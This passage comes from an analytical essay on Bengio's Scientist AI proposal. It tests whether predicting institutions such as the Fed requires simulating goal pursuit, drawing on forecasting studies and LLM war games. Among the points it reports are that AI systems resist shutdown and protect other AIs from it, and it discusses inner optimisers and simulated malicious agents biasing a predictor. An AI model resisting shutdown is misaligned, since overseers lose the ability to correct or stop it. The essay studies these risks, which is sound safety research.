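If the records strongly suggest that the finance ministry is deceiving investors, P_n will give a high probability to an account of the world that includes a deceptive ministry. Bengio and colleagues say that P_n can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because updating on evidence gives it no aims for its own answers. They add that developers could discover such an account by asking the system to explain the data. A predictor that gave a high probability to the malicious agent's existence would also predict harm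 from it, which should make the guardrail more cautious.

This last point holds only in some cases. The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering, so if the ministry will ruin its investors either way, the system's answer adds no risk and the guardrail allows it.

The main claim is convincing for P_n, which is a set of probabilities and not a process. But Q is a network that has to compute its answers, and it might do so by simulating the ministry's planning. If the simulation biased the answers, Q would depart from P_n. Bengio and colleagues treat that as an error in Q and rely on the safety bound to make it unlikely. The argument about P_n therefore can't by itself rule out a simulated ministry biasing Q's answers.

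### Objections from inside and outside

Many researchers worry about inner optimisers, processes that form inside a network during training and pursue aims nobody gave them. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser, too, would have to produce a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, which training doesn't reward.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because coordinating many actions is what an optimiser does. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that predicting people takes some optimisation, training will favour the machinery for it. The remaining defence is that training doesn't reward connecting that machinery to the Predictor's own answers. This is plausible, but a claim about what training rewards doesn't establish a value for C_bad.

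A network might also hold beliefs that it can't put into words. Researchers call the general problem of getting a network to reveal such beliefs eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer must state in ordinary language which unobserved facts it relies on, and that training penalises explanations whose probabilities don't support the conclusion. They admit that this solves only part of the problem. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of these statements might drift. In the ministry's case, a variable labelled "the ministry wants to calm investors" could come to stand for something else, and developers would misread the explanation. Bengio suggested testing for drift by comparing the statements' meanings with those an ordinary language model uses.

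Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but provide no finished algorithm, and one could be hard to write for cases like official statistics. "Inflation was 4.1 percent in May" could be a direct measurement or a claim by the statistics office. Treating it as a claim is the cautious choice, and the one their default suggests. But if developers do this for all government figures, few economic facts will remain in the factual category. If they treat the figure as a fact and the government has falsified it, the Predictor will learn the falsehood as a certainty.

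Bengio and colleagues expect the system to work despite a shortage of recorded facts, because it must estimate the truth of every claim it tries to explain. They assume that facts about the world will usually explain what people say better than other people's statements do. This assumption is reasonable for chemistry but less certain for financial markets and diplomacy, where officials often respond mainly to one another's words.

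*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique of the 2025 version of Scientist AI, argues that a system can't learn causes from passive data without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes usually come before effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. The critic also thinks that a question such as how to cure cancer could produce a plan that involves building an agent.

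Robert Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, similarly objected that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio agreed, and now wants to build a safe agent in roughly this way. Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading AI companies are advancing so quickly.

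### Questions that users may not ask

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two restrictions to prevent misuse of a public version of Scientist AI. Users could ask questions only in the factual wording, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make LSD.

Taken literally, the second restriction would also exclude "What will the government do?" and probably the question about the Fed's next decision, at least if the Fed or its members count as agents. Yet Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to say whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how companies and later governments respond. A user could also get around the restriction by asking whether the Fed's target range will be above 4 percent in November, which is a question about a number, but one that a committee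 chooses.

A narrower rule would fit the purpose better. The chemist question is dangerous because the answer would contain instructions, whereas a forecast of an interest-rate decision usually does not teach anyone a dangerous skill. Fornasiere and colleagues already propose using another copy of Scientist AI to filter out questions whose answers are likely to cause significant harm, and this could handle most dangerous questions without a ban on forecasting governments. The restriction applies to public users, and the guardrail itself would still have to predict how people and institutions will react.

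### Whether imitation already instils goals

LawZero has described ordinary language models in two ways that sound different. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model trained to match the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed as a predictive model, though developers can easily make it so through further training or the software around it. They add in a note that the model often behaves like an agent when it generates text, because it imitates humans, who are agents. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* goes further and describes goal-directedness, along with good and bad objectives, as partly "baked" into a model by imitation. It says that reinforcement learning then strengthens these tendencies.

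The two accounts are compatible if the first describes the simulator and the second describes its characters. But *Goals Without Authors* also uses the point to explain why AI systems resist being shut down, and treats that drive as the model's own. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that models also protect other AIs from shutdown, which is hard to explain as a way of earning reward and looks like something people would do, suggesting that it comes from imitation. This doesn't show whether the drive belongs to the predictor or to the character it is playing, and many of the systems that behaved this way had also been through post-training.

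The difference affects how much contextualization has to achieve. If imitation gives goals only to the characters, a language model that merely reports probabilities may already be close to what LawZero wants, and contextualization mainly helps by letting users ask about facts. If imitation gives goals to the predictor, contextualization has to prevent this, even though the rewritten records still contain everything the ministry said. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes this complaint, arguing that training on human data brings back an AI that can play a malicious character.

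Bengio and colleagues nearly concede part of it. They argue that Scientist AI keeps all of a language model's expressive power, because anyone with full access to it could ask for the probability that a document continues with a particular word. A short program could use those probabilities to generate a ministry's statement word by word. The program would then simulate the ministry and its aims just as an ordinary language model would.

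## How much goal-directed computation it takes to predict an institution

What makes a ministry predictable determines how much of its planning a program must reproduce to predict it. Under the argument from compression, a predictor might need to plan in unfamiliar situations but could use a formula for an ordinary interest-rate decision. Economists have tried many ways of forecasting the Fed's decisions. Some models treat the committee as a single decision-maker, some simulate its members, and some don't attribute any aims to it.

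### Three models of one government

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, each using a different model of how governments act. In the rational actor model, a state acts like one person who has aims, considers the options and picks the best. In the organisational model, a state's actions are the output of large organisations following standard procedures. In the bargaining model, a state's actions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests, and may be something none of them wanted.

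The models explain different facts. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but its crews then built the launch sites without camouflage and in the pattern they used at home, which American analysts recognised in aerial photographs. The crews' standard way of building missile sites explains this far better than a single actor's desire for secrecy would.

Allison wanted to explain decisions, but each model also works as a recipe for forecasting them, and the recipes call for different computations.

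| Model | What a predictor of the Fed would compute | Whose goals it would simulate pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Which interest rate best serves the Fed's targets | The committee's |
| Organisational routine | What the Fed usually does in such circumstances | Nobody's |
| Bargaining | What each member wants and what the chair can get through a vote | Each member's |

All three models seem to fit the Fed to some extent. In 2018 it raised rates in March, June, September and December and held them at the other four meetings. A predictor that used only the rule "raise rates at every second meeting" would have been right all year. In a 2025 draft of their paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair cite research showing that fewer than 6 percent of votes between 1978 and 2023 were dissents, and that members usually settle on the chair's proposal before the meeting starts. That looks like routine,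 but the presidents of the regional banks dissent far more often than the governors in Washington, whose careers depend more on going along with the chair. The bargaining model explains this kind of difference.

### A formula with the goal built in

The economist John Taylor published the best-known formula for a central bank's behaviour in 1993:

i = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y + 2.

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The last 2 is what Taylor took to be the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation.

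In early July 2026, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was about 3.3 percent. If output was at its sustainable level, the rule gives 3.3 + 0.65 + 0 + 2 = 5.95 percent. The Fed kept the middle of its target range at 3.625 percent that month.

A forecaster can do much better by assuming that the Fed moves only part of the way towards Taylor's figure at each meeting. If it moves a tenth of the way, the forecast becomes 0.9 × 3.625 + 0.1 × 5.95 = 3.86 percent, roughly a quarter-point rise. The Fed made a rise of that size in September, one meeting later. The one-tenth is illustrative, but real central banks do tend to move in small steps.

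Both versions contain the Fed's goal, as the number 2, but neither compares raising rates with cutting them, so they clearly represent a goal without simulating its pursuit. The plain rule also forecasts poorly, so it doesn't show that simple methods are enough to forecast well.

### Twelve simulated members

Kazinnik and Sinclair built a forecaster based on the bargaining model and tested it on all 218 Fed meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The forecaster uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to simulate each of the twelve voters in turn. For each voter, GPT-4o receives the member's biography and policy leanings, the economic figures available at the time, and the Fed's previous statement and interest rate. It outputs a recommended rate, reasons for it and a confidence level.

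The program converts a confidence of c into a spread of 25(1 − c)/c basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around the recommended rate. A member who is 85 percent confident has a spread of 4.4 basis points, and one who is 50 percent confident, 25. The members discuss the economy and then the rate. Those with wider spreads shift further when they hear an argument. The chair then proposes a rate and everyone votes. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates instead.

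To see what discussion adds, Kazinnik and Sinclair fed the members' initial opinions into a mechanical voting model, in which the chair proposes the median opinion and members accept any proposal close enough to their own. They ran the model 10,000 times with random variation and took the median result. The table compares these two methods with assuming no change and with a version of the Taylor rule.

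| Forecast | Average error, all 218 meetings (basis points) | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Direction correct when the rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated discussion and vote | 8.3 | 12.8 | 92% |
| Mechanical vote on the same opinions | 7.5 | 13.6 | 91% |
| No change | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 | 66% |

Always predicting no change does well overall because the Fed left rates unchanged at 144 of the meetings. That prediction is wrong at the other 74, where both simulations usually got the direction right and the size roughly right.

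The mechanical vote was slightly more accurate than the discussion overall. The figures imply that when the Fed held rates, the discussion was off by about 6.0 basis points and the mechanical vote by 4.4. The discussion was slightly more accurate only when rates changed. In a separate run without any discussion, the average error was 8.0 basis points. Replacing the voting rule with a simple median, a supermajority or unanimity gave average errors between 8.2 and 8.7. Discussion did affect agreement, since removing parts of it raised dissent by about 40 percent.

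An earlier draft found the opposite. At a European Central Bank conference in March 2026, Holm-Hadulla (2026) summarised that draft in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* as showing that discussion cut the error by 29 percent. Because the effect changed sign between drafts, it is probably small. Holm-Hadulla also noted that the simulation was much less accurate when the program did not reset it to the true interest rate before each meeting. The 8.3 basis points therefore measure how well it predicts one step from a known starting point.

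These results count against the idea that a predictor must run an agent at the level of the central bank. Once the program had twelve opinions, it could predict the committee's decision by taking something close to their median, which is not a goal-directed calculation. Any goal-directed reasoning that the forecasts needed must have gone into producing the opinions.

### What the model already knew

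GPT-4o's training data included accounts of most of these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair prompted it for the Fed's decision without economic data, it gave the correct rate change for 97 percent of them. They argue that the simulation doesn't rely on memorized outcomes. Its average error was 8.2 basis points at the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023, and 9.1 at the 22 meetings afterwards. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall correctly, such as the emergency cut of March 2020.

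The second point is good evidence that the simulated members weren't just reciting the answers. The first is weaker evidence, because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed never raised rates at those meetings and cut them by a total of 1.75 percentage points, so a forecast of no change would have been off by an average of 8.0 basis points, compared with 13.1 at the earlier 196 meetings. The simulation therefore beat the no-change forecast by about five basis points at the earlier meetings, whose outcomes could have been in the model's training data, and lost to it by about one at the later meetings, whose outcomes could not.

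Twenty-two meetings are too few for a firm conclusion. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the simulation, which gives exact figures and so tends to be off by a few basis points even when it correctly expects no change. But the results for direction are similar. Over the 23 meetings from September 2023, the simulation correctly classified 18 as rises, cuts or holds, while predicting "no change" every time would have been right for 17. As a warning, Kazinnik and Sinclair cite Alam and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked competitive on past data but became inaccurate when it had to predict the real future.

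So the long backtest may overstate how well simulated members forecast decisions that nobody has written about yet. The comparison between discussion and the mechanical vote is more robust, because both start from the same opinions and are affected by anything the model memorized in training.

### Whether the members pursue goals

If GPT-4o works out what each of the twelve central bank officials should do to get what that official wants, it is still computing how to pursue goals, but for twelve people instead of one institution. The concern that the predictor contains an agent would then apply to each official it simulates.

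The members' opinions for April 2026 suggest that the simulation does something simpler, mostly basing each recommendation on whether the member is a hawk, a dove or neutral. The middle of the target range was 3.625 percent, and the five members whom the simulation treats as neutral each recommended 3.62 percent on average. The three hawks averaged between 3.85 and 3.88 percent, about a quarter-point higher, and the four doves between 3.38 and 3.52, mostly about a quarter-point lower. If we ignore the economic data and assume that every hawk wants a quarter-point rise, every dove a quarter-point cut and everyone else no change, the average is 3.60 percent, close to the simulation's 3.62. The simulated Beth Hammack, a hawk, opened by saying, "Before seeing today's data, I expected to recommend a rate hike."

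A one-word label for each member is therefore nearly enough to predict the result of that meeting, and the label is a represented goal. But the members also respond to circumstances. In another experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair described an economy that was losing jobs, with unemployment rising from 4.3 to 5.4 percent while inflation stayed above 3 percent. Over four meetings, the existing committee cut rates by 0.66 points. When historical hawks took four of the twelve seats, the committee raised rates by 0.43 points, and when historical doves took them, it cut rates by 1.24 points. The members seem to have weighed the same bad news differently, which a fixed label for "wants a rise" would not produce.

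Changing the committee's official goal had much less effect. When Kazinnik and Sinclair told the simulated committee to care only about inflation during the surge of 2021–22, rates rose by about 6 basis points a meeting compared with the usual mandate. Inflation was high and unemployment was falling in those years, so both mandates called for higher rates. The experiment with the hawks and doves, by contrast, set the two goals against each other and let the differences build up over four meetings. The two results therefore don't show that the members' goals matter much more than the institution's.

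A simulation can also forecast a decision closely when its simulated members have different preferences from the real ones. In April the simulated Neel Kashkari was a dove, and across the forward runs he was among those who most often dissented in favour of a cut. At the real meeting in July, the Federal Reserve (2026) recorded three votes for a rise, from Hammack, Lorie Logan and Kashkari. In *Statement on My FOMC Dissent*, Kashkari (2026) explained that inflation had been above target for more than five years. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Lisa Cook, another simulated dove, voted with Hammack for a rise in October. Both Kashkari and Cook may have changed their minds as prices rose over the summer, which a profile written in April could not anticipate. Kazinnik and Sinclair's recorded forecast for July, 3.58 percent, was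 still within 5 basis points of the actual rate.

*MiniFed* shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its simulated committee matched the Fed's decision at six of the eight meetings in 2018. Among members who took part for all or nearly all of the year, the share of votes that the simulation matched ranged from 37.5 to 87.5 percent. Mistakes about individuals partly cancel in a vote, so an institution can be easier to predict than the people in it. Correctly forecasting the Fed's decisions is therefore poor evidence that the simulation has reproduced anyone's aims.

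None of this shows what GPT-4o computes while it writes a member's recommendation. It might compare the likely effects of raising rates and holding them, or it might just write what hawks usually say. A model that did the first could make exactly the same forecast errors as a model that did the second.

### One forecaster or many

A more direct way to test whether simulated members are necessary is to give a single model the same information, tell it that it is the committee, and compare the results. None of these studies of the Fed reports that comparison. Even Kazinnik and Sinclair's mechanical vote begins with twelve simulated opinions.

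*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) appears far more accurate than the earlier *MiniFed*. It simulated three types of committee member and correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024, compared with five for a linear regression. But it also used the probabilities implied by interest-rate futures, and market prices shortly before a meeting usually predict the decision correctly. An agent that repeats the most likely outcome according to those prices will therefore be right nearly every time, whatever role it plays. On the prediction market Kalshi, the outcome that traders rated most likely the day before was correct for every Fed meeting from 2022 through June 2025, according to a working paper by Diercks and colleagues reported in Fortune (2026).

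The closest thing to a test is *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs*, which had GPT-4o-mini predict the Fed's interest-rate decisions at 60 meetings chosen to be difficult. The set had 30 holds, 15 rises and 15 cuts, and left out any meeting where the Fed made the same decision as at the meeting before or after. Forecasts were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a forecaster catches more of each kind of decision with fewer false alarms. Asking the model seven times and taking the majority answer scored 0.399. Giving the seven copies different outlooks, from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish, raised the score to 0.415, and letting them respond to one another's answers raised it to 0.476.

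This is only weak evidence for simulating a committee and against Kazinnik and Sinclair's finding about discussion. Even the best version was right at only 31 of the 60 meetings, and a forecaster who always said "hold" would have been right at 30, although its F1 score would be only 0.22. The prompts also asked each copy to predict the central bank's decision, not to give a preference of its own, so a hawkish outlook amounts to a bias towards predicting rises. Neither side of the comparison simulates the Fed, because one is a panel of biased forecasters who argue with each other and the other is a single forecaster polled seven times.

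Someone could easily run the missing test, which is to predict the outcomes of Kazinnik and Sinclair's 218 meetings with a single prompt. If those predictions also came within about 8 basis points, prediction would not require simulating the members as separate characters. The single model might still consider the members' aims internally, and the size of its error would not show whether it did.

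### Institutions whose rules do most of the work

Some institutions are predictable even when we know very little about what anyone in them is trying to achieve. Legislatures are the best-studied case. Political scientists describe each member by a point on a line, usually running from left to right, and each vote by two points, one for the bill and one for the outcome if it fails. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal estimated these positions for the whole history of the US Congress. Using one or two dimensions, their method correctly classifies well over 80 percent of individual votes.

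A simple version gives the probability that a member at position x votes for a bill at position b over a status quo at q as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(x − q)² − (x − b)²])).

If a member is at 0.4, a bill at 0.5 and the status quo at −0.1, the member's squared distance is 0.01 from the bill and 0.25 from the status quo, so with β = 10 the chance of a yes vote is 92 percent. The formula compares the two options by how close they come to what the member wants, but a predictor can do without this apparent bit of simulated goal pursuit. Which option is closer depends only on which side of the midpoint, 0.2, the member is on, so the predictor can store one number for each member and one cutting point for each bill.

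The method is seriously limited for forecasting. It estimates a bill's position from the votes themselves, so it cannot predict where an unusual bill will fall or explain why party leaders brought it to a vote. Planning matters most in these parts of a legislature's behaviour.

Markets can produce orderly results with even less goal-directed computation. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and a seller can supply it for 6. The buyer's program makes a random bid of up to 10, and the seller's makes a random offer of 6 or more. If they trade, the price falls between 6 and 10, and together they gain 4. A buyer who values the item at 3 can never trade with this seller. Markets of these "zero-intelligence" traders captured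 nearly all the possible gains, about as much as markets of human traders did.

A predictor of such a market could get the overall result right by representing the auction's rules and the traders' limits, but it would do worse on details. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that the random traders' prices settle near the theoretical level only under some patterns of supply and demand, and that under other patterns the traders need to learn. The ban on losses also reflects a goal in a small way, although the traders do nothing to further it.

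Armen Alchian made a related argument about companies in 1950. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on random roads and only one road has petrol stations, an observer can predict where travellers will still be driving the next day, even though none of them planned their route. Competition similarly removes companies that lose money, so an economist can predict that most of the remaining companies will have low costs, whether through reasoning or luck. This works for an industry over years, but it gives little help in predicting what one company's board will decide at its next meeting, which is the kind of question people are more likely to ask a language model.

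### When a predictor has to think ahead

Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation was least accurate when the Fed made unusual moves. In March 2020 the Fed cut rates by a full percentage point in an emergency meeting, and the simulated committee cut by about 0.35 points. At four meetings in 2022 the Fed raised rates by 0.75 points. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the simulation as taking half-point steps at these meetings, but the rates they list imply steps of only 0.23 to 0.38 points. In September 2024 the Fed began cutting rates with a half-point cut, and the simulated rate barely changed. The main exception to this pattern of moving too little is October 2008, when the Fed cut by half a point and the simulation cut by a whole point.

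A forecaster would make this error if it had learned which way the Fed moves in given conditions, and how far it usually goes, without working out how far it needed to go this time. The error is consistent with the suspicion that the simulated members rely mostly on stances and habits. It doesn't prove that more planning would have helped, since the September 2024 cut also surprised the markets, even though many traders had thought hard about it.

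Routine can also fail when people who normally agree stop agreeing. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's backtest, the chair's proposal passed 98 percent of the time, so the rule "the committee adopts whatever the chair proposes" works very well for ordinary meetings. They then simulated a meeting at which the President had secretly pressed the chair to propose 2.625 percent, a percentage point below the current rate. The rule would predict 2.625, but nearly all the other members voted against the proposal, and the committee fell back on its median, 3.80 percent. Without the pressure it would have been 3.81. A predictor using only the rule would have missed by more than a percentage point, while one that modeled what the other eleven members wanted and what happens when a proposal fails could have got it right. These officials were simulated, but the same reasoning applies to real ones.

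The voting procedure also matters more when a decision has several parts. Holm-Hadulla points out that central banks choose words as well as rates, and may have to decide about asset purchases at the same time. The median member's preference can beat any alternative when the options lie on a single scale, but there may be no such winner when they vary along two or more dimensions. Suppose three members must choose between raising rates, holding them with a warning of a rise to come, and holding them with no warning.

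| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Raise | Warn | Say nothing |
| Member B | Warn | Say nothing | Raise |
| Member C | Say nothing | Raise | Warn |

Suppose a majority of a central bank's committee prefers raising rates to issuing a warning, a majority prefers a warning to saying nothing, and a majority prefers saying nothing to raising rates. If the members vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. A chair who wants to raise rates can first put a warning against saying nothing. The warning wins, then loses to raising rates. A chair who wants to say nothing can start with raising rates against a warning. Knowing every member's preferences is therefore not enough to forecast the decision. The predictor also has to know what the chair wants and work backwards to the order of votes. This is simulated goal pursuit,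 although the goal is the chair's and not the bank's.

Bargaining between institutions raises the same difficulty. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) has language models play a government bureau and the parliamentary committee that funds it. Only the bureau knows what a programme costs, so the committee has to rely on its report. Before running the models, Onami and colleagues work out what a rational bureau would do if it could make one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

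Suppose that Q units of the programme are worth 10Q − 0.5Q² to the committee and cost the bureau 4Q + 0.5Q². The committee would do best with 3 units. The bureau can ask for any budget up to the programme's full value to the committee, and it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. If it cares equally about running a large programme and having money left over, it maximises Q(6Q − Q²) and proposes 4 units. It asks for 32, spends 24 and keeps 8, and the committee gains nothing. To find this answer, someone has to work out which proposals the committee would accept and then which of those the bureau would like most.

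However, someone has to work out the answer only once, because for a bureau with those priorities it is always a third more than the committee wants, whatever the costs and benefits. A predictor could learn that from examples. In the simulation itself, though, the two sides exchange offers for up to five rounds, and the committee has to judge whether the bureau is exaggerating its costs. A short formula is much less likely to predict the outcome of that negotiation, or of one under rules that neither side has used before.

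International crises combine all these difficulties. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy and his advisers compared an air strike with a blockade largely by asking how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond. A forecaster had no series of earlier nuclear crises from which to learn a routine, so predicting the blockade would have required some version of the same reasoning, including Kennedy's guesses about Khrushchev's aims. But the same forecaster would have predicted the crews building the launch sites better by assuming they would follow routine. Different acts of one government can require different computations, even within one crisis.

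### Forecasting the Fed in 2026

The Fed's decisions this year allow a small comparison on events that could not have been in any model's training data. In April, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts for the rest of the year. Their program predicted a cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times, so each forecast was out by 12.5 basis points. A corrected version of the program gets both right, but they ran it after the decisions had been made. The original forecasts were 4 basis points out for July and 12.5 too low for both September and October. Their average error over the five meetings was 10.8 basis points, compared with 10.0 for assuming in April that rates would never change.

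Forecasters can also predict the decision directly, without simulating anyone. On June 23, *Fed decision in Jul 2026?* (2026), from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gave a 73 percent chance that the Fed would hold rates in July, which it did, and a 25 percent chance of a quarter-point rise. The forecast was based on the committee's recent unanimous vote to hold and the view that it was unlikely to change course at a meeting for which it publishes no new economic projections. This reasoning follows Allison's organisational model, and the forecast also used futures prices as evidence.

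The markets predicted well over a longer period. Minutes of the Federal Reserve's July meeting (2026) show that investors then saw about a one-in-three chance of a rate rise that month and fully expected one by September, when it came. But the median respondent to the Fed's survey of market participants expected no change that year or the next.

A handful of meetings is too few to rank these methods, but the twelve simulated officials did not clearly outperform approaches that use far less computation. Those simpler forecasts may still depend on goal-directed reasoning, because futures prices reflect the judgments of thousands of traders, many of whom make a living by working out what the Fed wants and what it will do to get it. A predictor that takes the prices as input can use the results of that reasoning without repeating it. To predict a finance ministry whose decisions nobody trades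 on, it would have to find another shortcut or do more of the reasoning itself.

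## What models do, and what is found inside them, when they play governments and companies

A finance ministry is hard to predict when nobody trades on its decisions, but researchers now often have language models play such governments in invented crises. These games show how a model behaves when it plays Denmark or Russia, and whether it acts as if that country had steady aims. To learn what produces the behaviour, researchers have to measure and change the network's internal activity. They have done so for characters and short plans, but apparently not for an institution's goals.

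### Working backwards from choices

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight leading models play out the American campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark. The models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, applying economic pressure, appealing to an international body or conceding. The 3,604 games produced 108,120 choices.

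From the choices, Adl and Williams estimated what each model seemed to care about. They assumed that a player values an action a at

u(a) = α·Δx_i + β·κ·Δx_j − γ·|Δx_i − Δx_j| − δ·norm(a) − η·lie(a).

Δx_i is the player's own gain and Δx_j is the other side's. κ is 1 if the other side has just cooperated, −1 if it has just escalated and 0 otherwise. The last two terms penalise actions that break a norm or contradict the player's earlier commitments. The five weights represent self-interest, reciprocity, dislike of unequal outcomes, respect for norms and consistency. If a player picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(u(a)), a computer can search for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. This reverses the use of the formula for forecasting a central bank, by inferring a player's aims from its choices.

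As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only α, the weight on a player's own payoff, and δ, the penalty for breaking a norm, matter. An offer raises the player's payoff by 0.4, a concession lowers it by 0.5, and economic pressure raises it by 0.6 but breaks a norm. If a model makes offers nine times as often as concessions, then 0.9α = ln 9, so α is about 2.4. If it makes offers three times as often as it applies pressure, then 0.2α − δ = −ln 3, so δ is about 1.6. The real estimates use the same kind of comparison.

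The estimates differ greatly between models. The weight on norms is 4.64 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.56 for Mistral Large 3 and −1.17 for Kimi K2.6, whose choices are consistent with a slight preference for breaking norms. In the English-language games, 8.4 percent of Claude's choices were escalations, compared with 31.7 percent of Kimi's.

Adl and Williams caution that the weights describe a model under a role prompt, not a country. Their main estimates pool all six roles for each model, so they don't show whether a model has different preferences when it plays Denmark than when it plays Russia. In tests on artificial players with known weights, the method was better at ranking than at measuring, with average errors of 56 to 106 percent of the whole range of values.

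One prediction based on the weights also fails. According to the paper's theory, players should tend to cooperate when 3β + 4γ is greater than α. This inequality holds for all eight models, and by the widest margin for Kimi, yet Kimi escalated most.

A more basic problem is that the method assigns aims to anything that produces choices. Adl and Williams checked where their data came from and found that 2,185 of the 2,572 English-language game files record real calls to the models. Another 317 seem to come from a stand-in program that never called a model, and the origin of the other 70 is unclear. The main estimates include all three groups. None of the Danish or Chinese files count as records of real calls, which undermines one of the paper's most striking results. The United States gained concessions peacefully in 58 games, mostly when DeepSeek V3.2 played it, but 49 of those games were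 in Danish or Chinese.

The result for framing is stronger. When the English prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, escalations rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent of choices, and all eight models became more aggressive. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the rate was 10.9 percent. A player with steady aims might well respond to such news, but a model that continues a tense story in the same tone might also do so.

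### The same role in different models

To find out whether choices depend on the institution being played or the model playing it, an experimenter needs to have every model play every role, then compare different models in the same role and the same model in different roles. Adl and Williams report one such set of results, the share of moves that contradicted a player's earlier commitments. The table shows their results for half of the models and half of the roles.

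| Model | As the United States | As Denmark | As Greenland |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| Grok 4.2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 36.5% |

Across eight models and six roles, the role accounts for about 67 percent of the variation in these rates and the model for only 4 percent. The other 29 percent comes from particular pairings of model and role, such as Grok playing Greenland. Much of the role's share comes from Greenland. Without Greenland, the role accounts for 30 percent, the model for 15 percent and particular pairings for 55 percent. These rates include the stand-in program's games, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

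*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in story worlds, treats each choice as depending on how strongly the persona calls for an action and how willing the model is to take that action in any role. If these two influences simply multiplied, playing Greenland instead of the United States would raise the odds of a broken commitment by the same factor in every model. In the Greenland data, the odds rise by a factor of about 2 for Gemini and about 50 for Grok. The models therefore seem to differ in how they understand the role, not only in how willing they are to break a commitment.

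*ANIMASK* adds a third comparison by removing the persona and checking whether the model makes the same choice. A model playing NATO may appeal to an international body because NATO would, or because the model would do so in any role. Only the first would be evidence that the model represents what NATO wants.

A cleaner experiment on simulated social-media accounts found that the model running an account affected how many comments its posts received much more than the persona did. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 small social networks and rotated which model ran which persona. Each persona was a short biography and up to five old posts. With four models in the network, the model explained 31.7 percent of the variation in comments received, and the persona 5.6 percent. On data held back for testing, knowing the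 persona didn't help predict comments at all. The same persona drew 11.5 comments per post when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote for it and 8.9 when Mistral's Magistral Small did.

The two results may differ because the roles differ. A social-media persona is mainly a way of writing, whereas a player told to be Greenland also gets a position in the game, with a powerful neighbour making demands of it. Greenland's many broken commitments might therefore come from that position rather than from anything the models know about Greenland. An experimenter could test this by giving the same position to a player called "Country C". If the choices stayed the same, the name "Greenland" would not have affected them.

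*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which no countries were named. Two agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, without knowing how long the game would last. Across four models, 65 percent of games ended in an attack, though the models differed widely in how aggressive they were. When the agents knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. When they could send each other messages, 42.5 percent of games did. The models therefore have strategic habits even when no country is named, and they bring those habits to whatever country they play.

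### Two nuclear powers

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave the players fuller roles. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The president of State Alpha is cautious and worried about his image, and the premier of State Beta is unpredictable and dramatic. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Payne scored the actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions of the actions.

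Different models playing the same roles produced very different crises. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, which is 125 on the escalation scale. Claude and Gemini reached 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, in a 16-turn game. Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and calls Claude a calculating hawk and Gemini a madman.

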